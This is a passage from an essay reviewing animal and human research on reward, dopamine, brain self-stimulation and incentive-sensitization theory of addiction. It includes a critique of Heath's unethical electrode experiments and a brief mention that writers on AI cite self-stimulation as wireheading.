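A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas fits this well. In Byrnes's simplified description, one group of rats pressed a lever for salt water and got plain water free, while another group pressed for plain water and got salt water free. The experimenters then made the rats short of sodium and stopped delivering either liquid. The shortage affected how much the rats pressed, but those whose lever had brought only plain water pressed as much as those whose lever had brought salt water. The need for salt seems to have excited the rats in a place they connected with salt, without guiding them to the action that had produced it.

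Byrnes admits that other explanations remain. Laboratory rats may at times have been slightly short of salt and eaten slightly salty feed while they were, in which case the salt rats had learned by tasting after all. Earlier tasting may also explain a result with sugar. Shipley and Colwill, and then Dickinson and Balleine, failed to reproduce incentive learning when they used more dilute sugar water. Dickinson and Balleine suspected that weak sugar water tastes much like water, which every rat has drunk when thirsty, so the rats already knew what it was worth to them in that state.

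Most of the salt rats made liking reactions at the lever, but only after they had approached it. This weakens another possible defense of the pleasure account, that the rats approached because they enjoyed a remembered taste. It is safer to conclude that tasting sets the value of goals that take several steps to reach, while a bodily need can change how strongly a nearby cue attracts an animal without any new pleasure.

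### Reward as progress towards a goal

Everything so far assumes that food or water supplies the reward signal and that goals come afterwards. Some researchers think that adopting a goal can instead determine what counts as reward.

Juechems and Summerfield begin *Where does value come from?* with what they call the reward paradox. In a video game, the program shows the learner how many points it has just won. An animal that eats an apple in a forest receives no such score, so its own brain has to work out how good the apple tastes.

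Their solution extends older theories of bodily balance. The brain holds a *setpoint* for each need, and reward is whatever brings the animal closer to its setpoints:

reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. On a plot with one axis for each need, its distance from the point where both needs are met is √(3² + 4²) = 5. One unit of water would reduce that distance to √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, a reward of about 0.76. One unit of food would reduce it to √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.47, a reward of about 0.53. Once both needs are met, another unit of either would increase the distance, so the reward would be negative.

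Juechems and Summerfield then propose that people acquire other kinds of setpoints, for things like professional standing and moral worth. If a student decides to become a lawyer, passing an exam that law schools care about is rewarding, on this theory, because it moves her closer to her goal. If she had decided to become a chef, passing the same exam would not have moved her closer. Having a goal also spares her from comparing every possible future before she chooses how to spend the evening.

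This helps explain why people finish puzzles that bring them nothing and complete projects they know will lose money. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) explains the second case by distinguishing two states of mind. People weigh costs and benefits carefully while choosing a goal, but once they have taken one on, they mainly value progress towards it.

The evidence from brain scans is suggestive. Juechems had volunteers stock a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and paid them according to whichever animal they had fewer of. A person with two lions and six elephants earned two units. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region often linked with value, tracked how much each choice reduced the imbalance, not how many animals the person had. But the volunteers were earning money throughout, which Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge limits what the study can show. They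 also accept that liking alone drives some behaviour, such as when hungry animals drink saccharin solution, which contains no nourishment, or people take another bite of dessert when they are full.

### Rewards by instruction

If adopting a goal creates reward, then giving people an otherwise meaningless goal should make achieving it rewarding. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues tested this in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (2021). Their volunteers learned by trial and error, sometimes from familiar rewards and sometimes from abstract images they had never seen before, which counted as success only because the instructions made them the goal.

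People learned from the images in broadly the same way as from familiar rewards, and scans showed reward-like responses to the images in brain circuits that involve dopamine. According to *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, an earlier version of the study, people who did better on a separate test of executive function (the ability to hold a task in mind and control one's attention) were better at learning from goals. Scores on that test did not predict learning from familiar rewards in the same way.

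A person may have to keep an arbitrary goal in mind for it to work as a reward. In support of this, *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* found that people learned less accurately the more possible goals they had to remember. With consistent practice they seemed to store a simpler rule for recognising success, which freed their working memory for the task.

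*Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) raises a related doubt about earlier research on value. Most experimenters ask people to pick the best option, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits the instructions. Frömer and colleagues sometimes asked people to pick the worst. Both choices and brain activity then depended mainly on which option fitted the task, but they also found separate brain signals that tracked expected reward.

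These results don't prove that the volunteers valued the images for themselves. Rigoli points out that a person who follows instructions in a laboratory may want to feel capable, avoid boredom or impress the experimenter. The image would then be valued as a sign of progress toward something else. McDougle's results cannot rule this out, because someone who wants to impress the experimenter also has to remember which image is the goal. Scans also don't measure dopamine directly, so there is some doubt about whether the response to the images was the same signal that Schultz recorded in monkeys.

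### When the signal depends on the object

If the results mean what they appear to mean, a climber who decides to reach a certain summit gets a reward signal from her brain when she arrives, while a companion who came along for the exercise gets none. The summit produces the signal only because she first made it her goal, so it would be odd to say that she wanted only the signal and used the summit to get it. The signal then strengthens whatever she did on the way up, and perhaps her taste for summits. In a case like this she can value the summit and also respond to the signal, and the question of which one she values may have no single answer.

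The question remains, though, because someone who cared only about the signal could get it by adopting absurdly easy goals. People do a mild version of this when they write a finished task on a list just to cross it off. If the climber turned down an easier goal that would bring her just as much of the signal, that would show that the summit matters to her apart from the signal. This is the earlier choice test, with another goal offered in place of the button.

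### The nativist reply

De Font-Reaulx contrasts two views of what reward is in humans. *Nativists* identify it with the signals produced by innate triggers such as rich food, sex and injury, and hold that everything else gets its value by predicting those signals. On the *goal-based view*, which he attributes to Juechems and Summerfield among others, reward is the achievement of goals people have acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish.

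Nativism makes love and science look like indirect ways of getting food. The goal-based view has trouble explaining how anyone acquires goals. Learning a new final goal requires something to learn from, and if that is another acquired goal, the same question arises about it, and so on without end. Juechems and Summerfield admit that it would be circular to say that people choose goals for the reward when reward is progress towards a goal. Simple needs might lead to simple goals, which call for more complicated ones, and friends and advertisers might supply others, but they write that "we do not know how goals are computed".

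De Font-Reaulx's own solution is that the mind always aims at one fixed quantity, which he calls basic value, and that innate signals are evidence about it. Other information can be evidence too. A man who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, although he has not tasted anything. But de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation, as the quantity that motivates a person in proportion to its size. It is hard to see what experiment could distinguish a brain that estimates this quantity from one whose values simply change.

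The nativist can reply that some innate signal has to start the process, which seems right about origins. Even Juechems and Summerfield treat the setpoints for food and water as innate. Innate signals could also cover more than food, sex and injury. Rigoli cites evidence that very young children seek company and cooperation in every culture studied, and that novelty attracts them even when it brings no other benefit. A child who wants to please adults already has a reason to adopt the goals they suggest, as does an adult who wants to please the experimenters in McDougle's brain-scanning study.

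People may still come to value more than the innate signals. Burke and colleagues (2010), in *Pleasures of the Brain*, describe experiments in which rats worked for cues that had come before food. The rats first learned that one light led to a pellet of one flavour and a second light to a pellet of another flavour, which they liked equally. Then the second light came on together with a sound, and the first flavour followed. Because the second light already predicted something just as good, blocking should have kept the sound from gaining any general appeal. But the rats had not expected that particular flavour, so the sound could still become a sign of it.

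The rats pressed a lever about as much to hear the sound as to turn on the first light. Burke and colleagues then paired the first flavour with illness several times, which gave the rats the chance to taste it again. The rats stopped working for the sound but, relative to a control cue, worked as much for the light as before.

The sound behaved like a means, since it lost its appeal when the flavour it signalled turned bad. The light stayed appealing even after the food that had made it appealing became disgusting, which suggests that a cue can become an end in itself. Rigoli draws the same conclusion from a similar experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. An innate signal can therefore make something valuable to an animal without remaining the animal's goal. However, the rats may have been pressing for the dopamine burst that a trained cue triggers, not for the light.

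## Self-stimulation: what the animal at the lever is after

An experimenter can test whether an animal will work for a burst of dopamine alone by taking away both the food and the light and letting the animal stimulate its own brain. This is called *self-stimulation*. It is the laboratory version of the button in the choice test, and writers on AI often cite it as a real case of wireheading.

James Olds discovered self-stimulation at McGill University in 1953. He put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open field about five feet square and pressed a hand-held button to give it a quarter-second of current when it came to a certain place. Other researchers had been finding brain sites where animals avoid stimulation, and Olds more or less expected the rat to stay away. Instead it kept going back to where it had last received the current, according to the National Academy of Sciences'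 biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) then reported that rats would press a lever to give themselves the current. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) credits that article with bringing pleasure into the brain, though what the article showed was that rats would work for the current.

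In the usual apparatus, as *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes it, a rat stepped on a pedal to send current through fine silver wires into its brain for at most half a second. To get more, it had to let go and press again. Without current, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay where they stood to look out of the box. After that, they pressed five times an hour or less. With current, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour, and with electrodes in the best sites they reached 5,000 or even 7,000 presses an hour. Of 76 electrodes that Olds placed more or less at random, 36 were at sites that rats stimulated repeatedly and 11 were at sites that they avoided stimulating.

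Olds wondered whether being in a small box simply made rats press compulsively, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze. Hungry rats learned the maze almost as fast for stimulation as other hungry rats did for food, and ended up running just as quickly. Well-fed rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach another pedal, and they accepted more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would for a meal.

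The effect of the current depended on where the electrode was. At some sites rats pressed more when they were hungry, and at others male rats pressed more when they had more testosterone. Where one of these factors strongly affected pressing, the other tended to have the opposite effect. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, found that stimulation at some rewarding sites in monkeys activates neurons that also respond to the sight or taste of food when the monkey is hungry. A rat at the lever may therefore be getting something its brain treats like food or sex, rather than a single all-purpose signal.

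### The rats that starved

The popular story that rats press for pleasure until they die, with food beside them, goes back to a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy in which rats could get food for only one hour a day. During that same hour, a second lever delivered brain stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on the second lever that they did not eat enough to live.

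That is a remarkable choice for an animal that has not eaten for twenty-three hours. But under this feeding schedule, a rat that turned to the stimulation first and could not stop missed its only meal of the day. A rat that always had food in its cage could press for an hour and eat afterwards, and this experiment gives no reason to think that it would starve.

Only some rats are insatiable. One of Olds's rats, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Another, with an electrode further forward in the septal area, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had access to the lever for one hour or all 24.

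### Why they give up so easily

A rat that has learned to press for food keeps pressing for a while after the food stops. Rats that press for brain stimulation often quit almost at once when the stimulation stops, which is surprising because they will cross an electrified grid to get it. They may also be slow to start again until the experimenter gives them a free pulse, which researchers call *priming*.

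One explanation is that each pulse creates a desire for the next, much as eating one peanut can make a person want the rest of the bowl. A rat pressing a lever for food is already hungry, but it has no bodily need for electric current, so the desire has to come from the current itself and may fade soon after it stops. In Berridge's terms, the stimulation would temporarily make the rat want whatever it associates with the current more strongly, including the lever.

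Olds's maze results show that this cannot be the whole explanation. On the first run of each day, before they had received any stimulation, his rats took on average over 100 seconds on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. They must have remembered something worth running for. (They were also hungry, and since hunger makes many rats press more, it may have done some of the work of a priming pulse.)

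In 1965 Pliskoff and colleagues showed that rats would press a lever 200 times to gain access to a second lever that delivered stimulation. The first lever was always available but produced no stimulation itself. Enough presses on it made the second lever slide out, and every press on that one was rewarded. Researchers had long believed that rats would work for stimulation only if it took little effort, but this apparently weak desire was partly a result of how experimenters had scheduled the stimulation.

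### A current that makes rats eat

Stimulating the lateral hypothalamus can make a rat that has eaten its fill start eating again. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate in response to the current also stimulated itself at a high rate through the same electrode. If the current makes a rat hungry, it is hard to see why the rat would work for it, because people do not generally try to make themselves hungrier. One possible explanation is that the current makes food taste better, so the rat both eats and presses the lever for pleasure.

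Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski (1968), in *Modification of motivated behavior elicited by electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus*, began with rats that very consistently did one thing when stimulated, such as eating, drinking or gnawing wood. They then took away the object each rat had used and kept stimulating the rat with other objects available. A rat that had always eaten might come to drink instead, just as consistently, with the electrode and the current unchanged. The current produced an urge to do something, rather than hunger in any ordinary sense, and the rat's surroundings and learning helped determine what it did.

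The objects are not completely interchangeable, though. Devor, Wise and colleagues, in *Physiological control of hypothalamically elicited feeding and drinking*, studied 17 rats that both ate and drank when stimulated. Giving them food beforehand reduced only the eating, and giving them water reduced only the drinking. Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski (1970), in *Reexamination of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation*, nevertheless describe significant differences between these urges and natural hunger and thirst. The findings are compatible if the current makes several objects more attractive and the rat's bodily state still affects how attractive each one is.

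Berridge and Valenstein tested the pleasure explanation in 1991, using the taste-reactivity test. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that stimulation made their rats eat over four times as much but did not increase their liking reactions to sugar. If anything, the rats showed more disgust.

This is good evidence that the current increases wanting for food without increasing liking for it, but weaker evidence about why rats press for the current. The test measures how much a rat likes sugar while the current is on, and the current itself might feel pleasant without changing the taste of sugar. Experiments on rats cannot settle whether it does, but a few people have also had electrodes implanted.

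### What patients said

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, began putting electrodes into psychiatric patients' brains in the 1950s. His best-known patient, whom he called B-19, pressed a button to stimulate himself and reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth". In Heath's 1972 account, the man protested whenever anyone took the unit away and pleaded for a few more presses.

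Heath was using the stimulation to try to make B-19, a gay man, heterosexual, and he arranged for B-19 to have sex with a prostitute as part of the treatment. The work was indefensible. Homosexuality is not an illness, and B-19 was a troubled young man in Heath's care who could not freely refuse. The work is also poor evidence, because the only account of what B-19 felt comes from Heath, who wanted the treatment to succeed and on whom B-19 depended.

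Even taken at face value, Heath's reports suggest that how often patients pressed a button was a poor measure of how much they enjoyed the stimulation. One patient in a 1963 paper explained that a button made him feel as if he were building up to an orgasm, and he kept pressing in the hope of reaching it, but never did. Another pressed most often for stimulation that irritated him, because it brought him close to a memory that he could not quite grasp.

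In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She found that stimulation also produced erotic feelings, and she came to spend whole days stimulating herself. She ignored her family, stopped washing, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

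She evidently got some pleasure from it, so her case does not show wanting without any liking. But her request to have the device taken away shows that her urge to use it conflicted with her considered wishes. A rat may feel a similar urge, but it cannot make such a request.

### Stimulating only dopamine neurons

Electrodes excite every kind of neuron near their tips, so none of these experiments shows that the rats or the patients were seeking dopamine. Optogenetics removed this difficulty. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) used a virus to give dopamine neurons in eight mice a light-sensitive protein. Four control mice received a virus without it.

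The eight mice were not hungry and had never earned anything by pressing a lever, but they quickly learned to press one for five seconds of laser. When the experimenters swapped the active and inactive levers, the mice they tested switched too. They pressed just as much in a second hour as in the first, with no sign of having had enough. When each stimulation required three presses and then five, four mice pressed enough to keep the number of stimulations about the same. Pressing fell at once when the laser stopped.

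In another test, the laser came on every ten seconds if a mouse left the lever alone, and each press delayed it by fifteen seconds. The mice soon pressed less. Pigeons in a similar position keep pecking a lit key even though this loses them grain, and a mouse drawn to the lever itself should have behaved more like them. The result suggests that the mice had been pressing for what the lever delivered, though only four took this test.

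Rossi and colleagues then let four mice keep the laser on for as long as they held the lever down. The presses became shorter over six days, whereas the mice should have learned to hold on if the stimulation were pleasant while it lasted. Rossi and colleagues conclude that the stimulation does not give an immediate pleasure that mice want to prolong. They leave open that it gives a delayed pleasure, or one that comes from the sudden drop when the laser goes off.

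A simpler way to save the pleasure explanation is to suppose that the start of stimulation might feel good and the continuation bad. Roberts found signs of this in cats in 1958. The cats would press for a half-second burst at some sites in the hypothalamus, although longer stimulation of the same sites was unpleasant enough to make them escape. The same reasoning protects the idea that mice value the dopamine signal itself, because a mouse might want a sudden burst of the signal but not a long one.

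### What a light and a tone add

In Rossi's experiment, pressing the lever delivered the laser, but the lever also moved, and both levers slid back into the wall after each press. Animals in most such experiments see or hear something along with the stimulation, and that sight or sound might be what they come to value. Wolff and Saunders (2024), in *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, removed these signals as far as they could. Their rats poked their noses into a port to receive one second of laser at 20 pulses a second, aimed at dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. For some rats, each stimulation came with a light in the port and a tone. Others got the laser alone. Control rats got the light, the tone and the laser, but their dopamine neurons did not respond to the laser.

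Rats that received only the laser poked more than the controls, so the stimulation could maintain the behaviour by itself. Rats that also received the light and tone poked more than twice as often as the laser-only rats, and some poked thousands of times in an hour. The difference appeared within the first ten minutes of the first session.

The controls poked very little, so the light and tone had almost no attraction of their own. Stimulation alone had some, and stimulation with the light and tone had far more than the sum of the two. This is roughly what one would expect if dopamine makes the port and its cues attractive, much as laser stimulation of the amygdala amplified the attraction of sucrose. One would also expect it if the light and tone simply helped the rats notice which of their movements had produced the stimulation, which is the credit assignment problem again.

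The extinction tests do not distinguish between these possibilities. When the experimenters turned off the laser, light and tone together, rats used to all three cut their poking by a larger proportion than rats used to the laser alone. They may have been poking partly for the light and tone, or they may have noticed sooner that something had changed. A more telling test would have been to turn off only the laser and see how long the rats kept poking for the light and tone.

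### Twenty pulses and fifty

A dopamine neuron that signals a prediction error fires at about 10 to 20 spikes a second, for around half a second. Self-stimulation experiments often use 50 pulses a second or more. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation*, Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) asked whether this difference matters, and what a rat thinks it is working for when it works for such stimulation. They gave six rats one-second trains at 20 pulses a second (20 Hz) and five rats one-second trains at 50 Hz.

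All the rats first learned that one sound came with sugar pellets and another with stimulation. They moved around more during both sounds as training went on, but went to the food dish only for the pellet sound. Next they learned to press one lever for pellets and another for stimulation. At first every press delivered a reward. The probability then dropped to one in five, and finally to one in ten.

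Both groups pressed vigorously for pellets throughout, and the 50 Hz rats did the same for stimulation. The 20 Hz rats pressed well enough when every press delivered stimulation, but they did not sustain their pressing once they had to work harder for it.

The last stage was a more elaborate form of Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer. The experimenters played the two sounds with both levers available but neither delivering anything. If a sound brings a particular outcome to mind, it should increase pressing on the lever for that outcome, which is called *specific transfer*. If it merely signals something good, it should increase pressing on both. The pellet sound produced specific transfer in both groups. The stimulation sound produced about as much specific transfer as the pellet sound in the 50 Hz rats, but had no reliable effect on either lever in the 20 Hz rats. Millard and colleagues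 found the same lack of transfer at 20 Hz in new rats trained with either food or stimulation but not both.

To check whether the 20 Hz laser was too weak to do anything, Millard and colleagues ran a blocking experiment on nine other rats. The rats first learned that two lights predicted two different foods. Then a new sound accompanied each light, followed by the usual food. Because the lights already predicted the food, the rats should have learned nothing about either sound. But with one of the sounds, the researchers delivered a 20 Hz train along with the food. When the rats later heard the sounds alone, they spent more time at the food dish during that one. The stimulation had made them learn about a sound they would otherwise have ignored, as in Steinberg's experiment.

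What they had learned was about the food. The experimenters let the rats eat the food that had followed this sound and then made some of them sick with lithium chloride, while the others got the injection six hours later. The rats that had been sick right after eating spent less time at the dish when they heard the sound. A sound that had merely picked up some general value from the dopamine should have stayed attractive. (The result for learning reached significance only on a one-sided test, but it agrees with earlier work.)

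These nine rats also pressed for 50 Hz stimulation, and those that had learned most from the 20 Hz trains tended to press most. Millard and colleagues take this as a sign that both frequencies acted on the same neurons, but I think nine rats are too few for this to be more than weak evidence.

They conclude that a natural prediction error drives an animal's learning about other things but is not itself a reward, whereas 50 Hz stimulation is an unnatural event that the rat treats as a specific outcome.

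The same rats that would not work for 20 Hz stimulation on the harder schedules poked their noses into a port a great many times when every poke produced it. That looks like wanting it badly. The prediction-error rule offers another explanation. Suppose the laser forces an error of +1 whenever it comes on, however much the rat expects it, and an unpaid press produces the usual negative error, −V. If a fraction p of presses pay, the value of pressing stops changing when the gains and losses balance:

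p × 1 = (1 − p) × V, so V = p/(1 − p)

A pellet worth 3 produces an error of 3 − V when it comes, so the value of pressing for it settles at 3p.

| Presses that pay | Value of pressing for the laser | Value of pressing for a pellet worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All | rises without limit | 3 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.11 | 0.3 |

The laser produces a prediction error that the rat cannot cancel by learning to expect the stimulation. When every poke triggers the laser, the value of poking therefore keeps rising and the rat pokes frantically. The value collapses as soon as some pokes fail to trigger the laser. The rat need not have the stimulation in mind at any point, because the frantic poking occurs simply because nothing corrects the strengthening of the poke. The assumption that expectation cannot cancel the error may not hold at 50 Hz, since Millard and colleagues cite evidence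 that expectation affects the dopamine released by high-frequency stimulation.

I chose the pellet's size to make the example work, but the measurements support treating the 20 Hz train as the smaller event. In recordings from seven neurons, the two trains produced about the same number of spikes, but the early spikes were closer together in the 50 Hz train. In three rats, the 50 Hz train released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens than the 20 Hz train did. Peak dopamine release from the 50 Hz train did not differ reliably from that of a food pellet, while the 20 Hz train released less than the pellet did.

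The 20 Hz rats may therefore have received a smaller reward, not something of a different kind. A crumb of sugar might not have kept them pressing ten times either. The lack of transfer is also less surprising because the sound had to revive pressing on a lever that these rats had largely given up. The test is weak evidence against general value too, since the pellet sound did not increase pressing on the other lever either, and pellets clearly have value to a hungry rat. The obvious next experiment would compare a 20 Hz train with a food reward small enough to release the same amount of dopamine.

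However, Fraser and colleagues reported in 2023 that rats would complete a chain of actions to stimulate dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. Wolff and Saunders say they chose their own 20 Hz trains to match the settings of other experiments, including this one. If the settings were comparable, 20 Hz stimulation can sustain more effort than Millard's rats put in.

### Whether it has to be dopamine

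Drugs that block dopamine reduce electrical self-stimulation, and at high doses they stop it. For about forty years the standard explanation was that electrodes excite fibres that are more excitable than dopamine neurons, that these fibres then make the dopamine neurons fire, and that the rat presses the lever for the resulting dopamine. Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020) argue that this explanation is wrong in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage in the final common*.

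Seven rats held down a lever to earn laser stimulation of their dopamine neurons. The experimenters varied the strength of the stimulation and how long a rat had to hold the lever to earn it, and measured how much of its time each rat spent working. Then they gave the rats a drug that makes released dopamine last longer.

The argument depends on the fact that reward levels off above a certain pulse rate. Suppose it takes 20 pulses a second to reach half the maximum reward, and the drug doubles the effect of dopamine. If dopamine acts *before* the stage where reward levels off, 10 pulses a second now have the effect of 20, and the rat will work for weaker stimulation. If dopamine acts *after* that stage, the rat still needs 20 pulses a second to reach half the maximum, but the maximum is twice as rewarding, so the rat will work harder for the stimulation.

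With laser stimulation, the drug made all seven rats willing to work more for the reward, and in six of them weaker stimulation was enough to produce half the maximum reward. In earlier experiments with electrodes, the same drug changed how much work rats would do but had almost no other effect. If the electrodes had worked by making dopamine neurons fire, the drug should have affected both kinds of stimulation in the same way. Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues therefore propose that two parallel routes, one through dopamine neurons and one that bypasses them, join further on.

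The comparison uses different rats from different experiments and relies on a long chain of modelling assumptions. If it is right, the rats that Olds watched in the 1950s may not have been pressing for a dopamine signal. Dopamine could still have affected how hard they were willing to work, which would explain why dopamine blockers stop rats from pressing.

### The signal, the sensation or the lever

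Animals at the lever followed the stimulation more closely than they should have if they were after only the lever and its cues. Rossi's mice switched levers when the laser did, stopped pressing when it stopped, and pressed less when pressing delayed it. In Wolff and Saunders's experiment, the light and tone had a strong effect only when dopamine accompanied them. Objects around the stimulation do become attractive, and Pliskoff's rats worked hard to make a lever come out. But no animal in these experiments kept choosing the lever over the stimulation, the way some pigeons choose the key over the grain.

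When stimulation is strong, a sensation is a better candidate for what the animal is after. The 50 Hz rats connected a particular sound with a particular lever through an outcome distinct from both food and a general expectation of reward. Heath's patients also described particular feelings, not all of them pleasant. Millard and colleagues go further and suggest that people who take drugs are seeking a specific sensory experience. Specific transfer shows that the rats' brains could tell this outcome from food, but they could do that without any feeling. The transfer doesn't separate a sensation from the dopamine signal itself, because the brain might have learned to recognise a large enough burst of dopamine. Millard and colleagues devalued only the food. Experimenters could also try making rats sick after 50 Hz stimulation, as they do with food, to see whether the rats stop pressing for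 it.

The remaining possibility is that the rat is after the dopamine signal itself. A rat can certainly learn to do what produces the signal, but the prediction-error rule guarantees this whether or not the rat wants it. Showing that the signal has become a goal requires evidence like that from the 50 Hz rats, in which a cue prompted the right action even when no action was rewarded. Millard's rats gave no such evidence when stimulated at close to the natural rate. Self-stimulation therefore supports the claim that animals *can* come to value something an experimenter produces by driving their dopamine neurons hard. Outside the laboratory, drugs are probably the closest equivalent to 50 Hz stimulation. But self-stimulation does not show that animals also come to value the signal through ordinary learning, in which it is smaller and always arrives with food, company or some other event.

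## Addiction as sensitized wanting

Cocaine can give a person a burst of dopamine, as a laser can for a rat at a lever, and some people keep taking cocaine even as they lose their jobs and families because of it. In *The neural basis of drug craving*, Terry Robinson and Berridge (1993) asked why such people crave drugs, why the craving lasts through long abstinence, and whether they want drugs because they like them. They answered with *incentive-sensitization theory*, which applies the separation of wanting from liking to addiction.

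The usual explanation at the time was that people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue in order to avoid withdrawal. But nicotine gives little pleasure and cocaine causes only mild withdrawal, and people become addicted to both. They also relapse long after withdrawal has passed. Robinson and Berridge explain this with four claims:

- Repeated drug use *sensitizes* the dopamine systems of some people, so that these systems respond more strongly to the drug and its cues than they did at first.
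- Dopamine produces wanting and not liking, so a sensitized person wants the drug more without enjoying it more.
- The extra wanting attaches to the drug and to whatever the person has learned to associate with it.
- Sensitization lasts for months or years, long after withdrawal has ended.

In Zhang and colleagues' model of wanting, sensitization would be a lasting rise in κ. Seeing a lighter would then give a smoker a stronger urge, even though smoking is no more pleasant than before and she need not expect it to be. Between cues she may feel no urge, because the theory holds that a sensitized system overreacts to drug cues but is not constantly overactive.

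Robinson and Berridge's theory is about people who feel intense urges to take drugs even when they sincerely want to quit, not about all drug use. They cite estimates that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that under 4 per cent of those who receive opioids for pain go on to misuse them. Many people who abuse drugs in their twenties stop by their thirties or forties, and may never have been sensitized.

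### Stronger responses with each dose

Many drug effects weaken with repetition, which researchers call tolerance. Robinson and Berridge (2000), in *The psychology and neurobiology of addiction*, illustrate the opposite with rats that had lost dopamine neurons on one side of the brain. Amphetamine makes such rats turn in circles. Over ten doses, given three or four days apart, the rats turned more and more. When later given half the usual dose, they turned more than others that had previously received only salt water.

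The theory also needs evidence that sensitized rats want things more, since turning in circles is not craving. Wyvell and Berridge provided some in 2001 by repeating their sugar-cue experiment with rats that had earlier received a series of amphetamine injections. The cue made these rats press harder than other rats did, even when they had no amphetamine in their brains. Robinson and Berridge also describe rats that drank more alcohol three months after their last dose of amphetamine.

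Sensitization is strongest when the doses are large and widely spaced. It varies greatly between animals, depending on their genes, sex hormones and past stress, and some rats hardly sensitize at all. Without this variation, the theory couldn't explain why most people who try a drug don't become addicted.

Some critics objected that sensitization was missing in rats that took cocaine for six or more hours a day, which many researchers regarded as the best animal model of addiction. Robinson and Berridge reply that tolerance hides the sensitization for the first few weeks, and that it appears after 30 days without the drug. They add that people mostly take drugs in binges, and that rats allowed to binge and pause show the strongest sensitization. This defence is reasonable, but if tolerance hides sensitization during very heavy use, the theory explains relapse after a month without the drug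 better than it explains continued use after months without a break.

### More dopamine in volunteers, less in users

In 2006, Isabelle Boileau and colleagues tested for sensitization in people. They gave ten healthy men three doses of amphetamine over five days, a fourth two weeks later and a fifth after a year. To estimate dopamine release, they scanned the men's brains using a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for receptors, so less tracer binds when there is more dopamine. The fourth and fifth doses released more dopamine than the first, and the men's physical and mental arousal also increased.

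The experiment had no comparison group that took a placebo on the same schedule, and the men were not addicted. Robinson and Berridge cite it as evidence that sensitization can last for years in people, although it followed the men for only one year. *The detrimental effects of emotional process dysregulation on decision-making in substance dependence* adds that other researchers have found enhanced dopamine function in former recreational stimulant users, but that difference could have predated their drug use.

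Scans of addicted people have often shown a weaker dopamine response to stimulants, whereas sensitization predicts a stronger one. In 1997 Nora Volkow and colleagues gave methylphenidate (Ritalin), which raises dopamine, to 20 detoxified cocaine users and 23 controls. The drug reduced tracer binding in the striatum, which falls as dopamine rises, by 9 per cent in the users and 21 per cent in the controls, and the users reported a weaker high. In 2007 Diana Martinez and colleagues found that the cocaine users whose dopamine responded least to amphetamine were the most likely to choose cocaine over money. If sensitized dopamine release drives people to take cocaine, the users with the largest response should have been the most likely to choose it.

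Robinson and Berridge reply that a weak dopamine system may be a result of addiction, because neurons reduce their dopamine receptors when drugs repeatedly raise dopamine levels. This answers the claim that low dopamine causes addiction, but it doesn't explain why the strong response their theory predicts is missing.

Their better reply is that sensitization depends on context. Sensitized animals often show the stronger response only in places where they have had the drug before, and cocaine users don't normally take the drug in a hospital scanner. In one study that they cite, cocaine users prepared the drug with their own equipment and did show the strong dopamine response. Boileau's result also fits, because her volunteers had taken their first dose in the scanner. Scanning the same addicted people with and without their usual equipment and surroundings would test this explanation. Many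 studies have found that drug cues strongly activate the relevant brain regions in addicted people, but most measured blood flow, which is only indirect evidence about dopamine.

Opioids are a further difficulty for incentive-sensitization theory. Rats keep taking heroin after experimenters deplete dopamine in their nucleus accumbens, and critics such as Aldo Badiani and David Nutt argue that opioid addiction does not depend on dopamine as stimulant addiction does. Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* that it can. Opioids suppress the neurons that normally inhibit dopamine neurons, and cues for heroin and fentanyl activate dopamine neurons in rats. Both sides could be partly right, since heroin might be rewarding without dopamine while the attraction of its cues depends on dopamine.

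### Parkinson's patients with new urges

Treatment for Parkinson's disease is closer to an experiment, because doctors deliberately raise patients' dopamine activity. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or gamble compulsively. Some patients who take dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly, develop urges they never had before.

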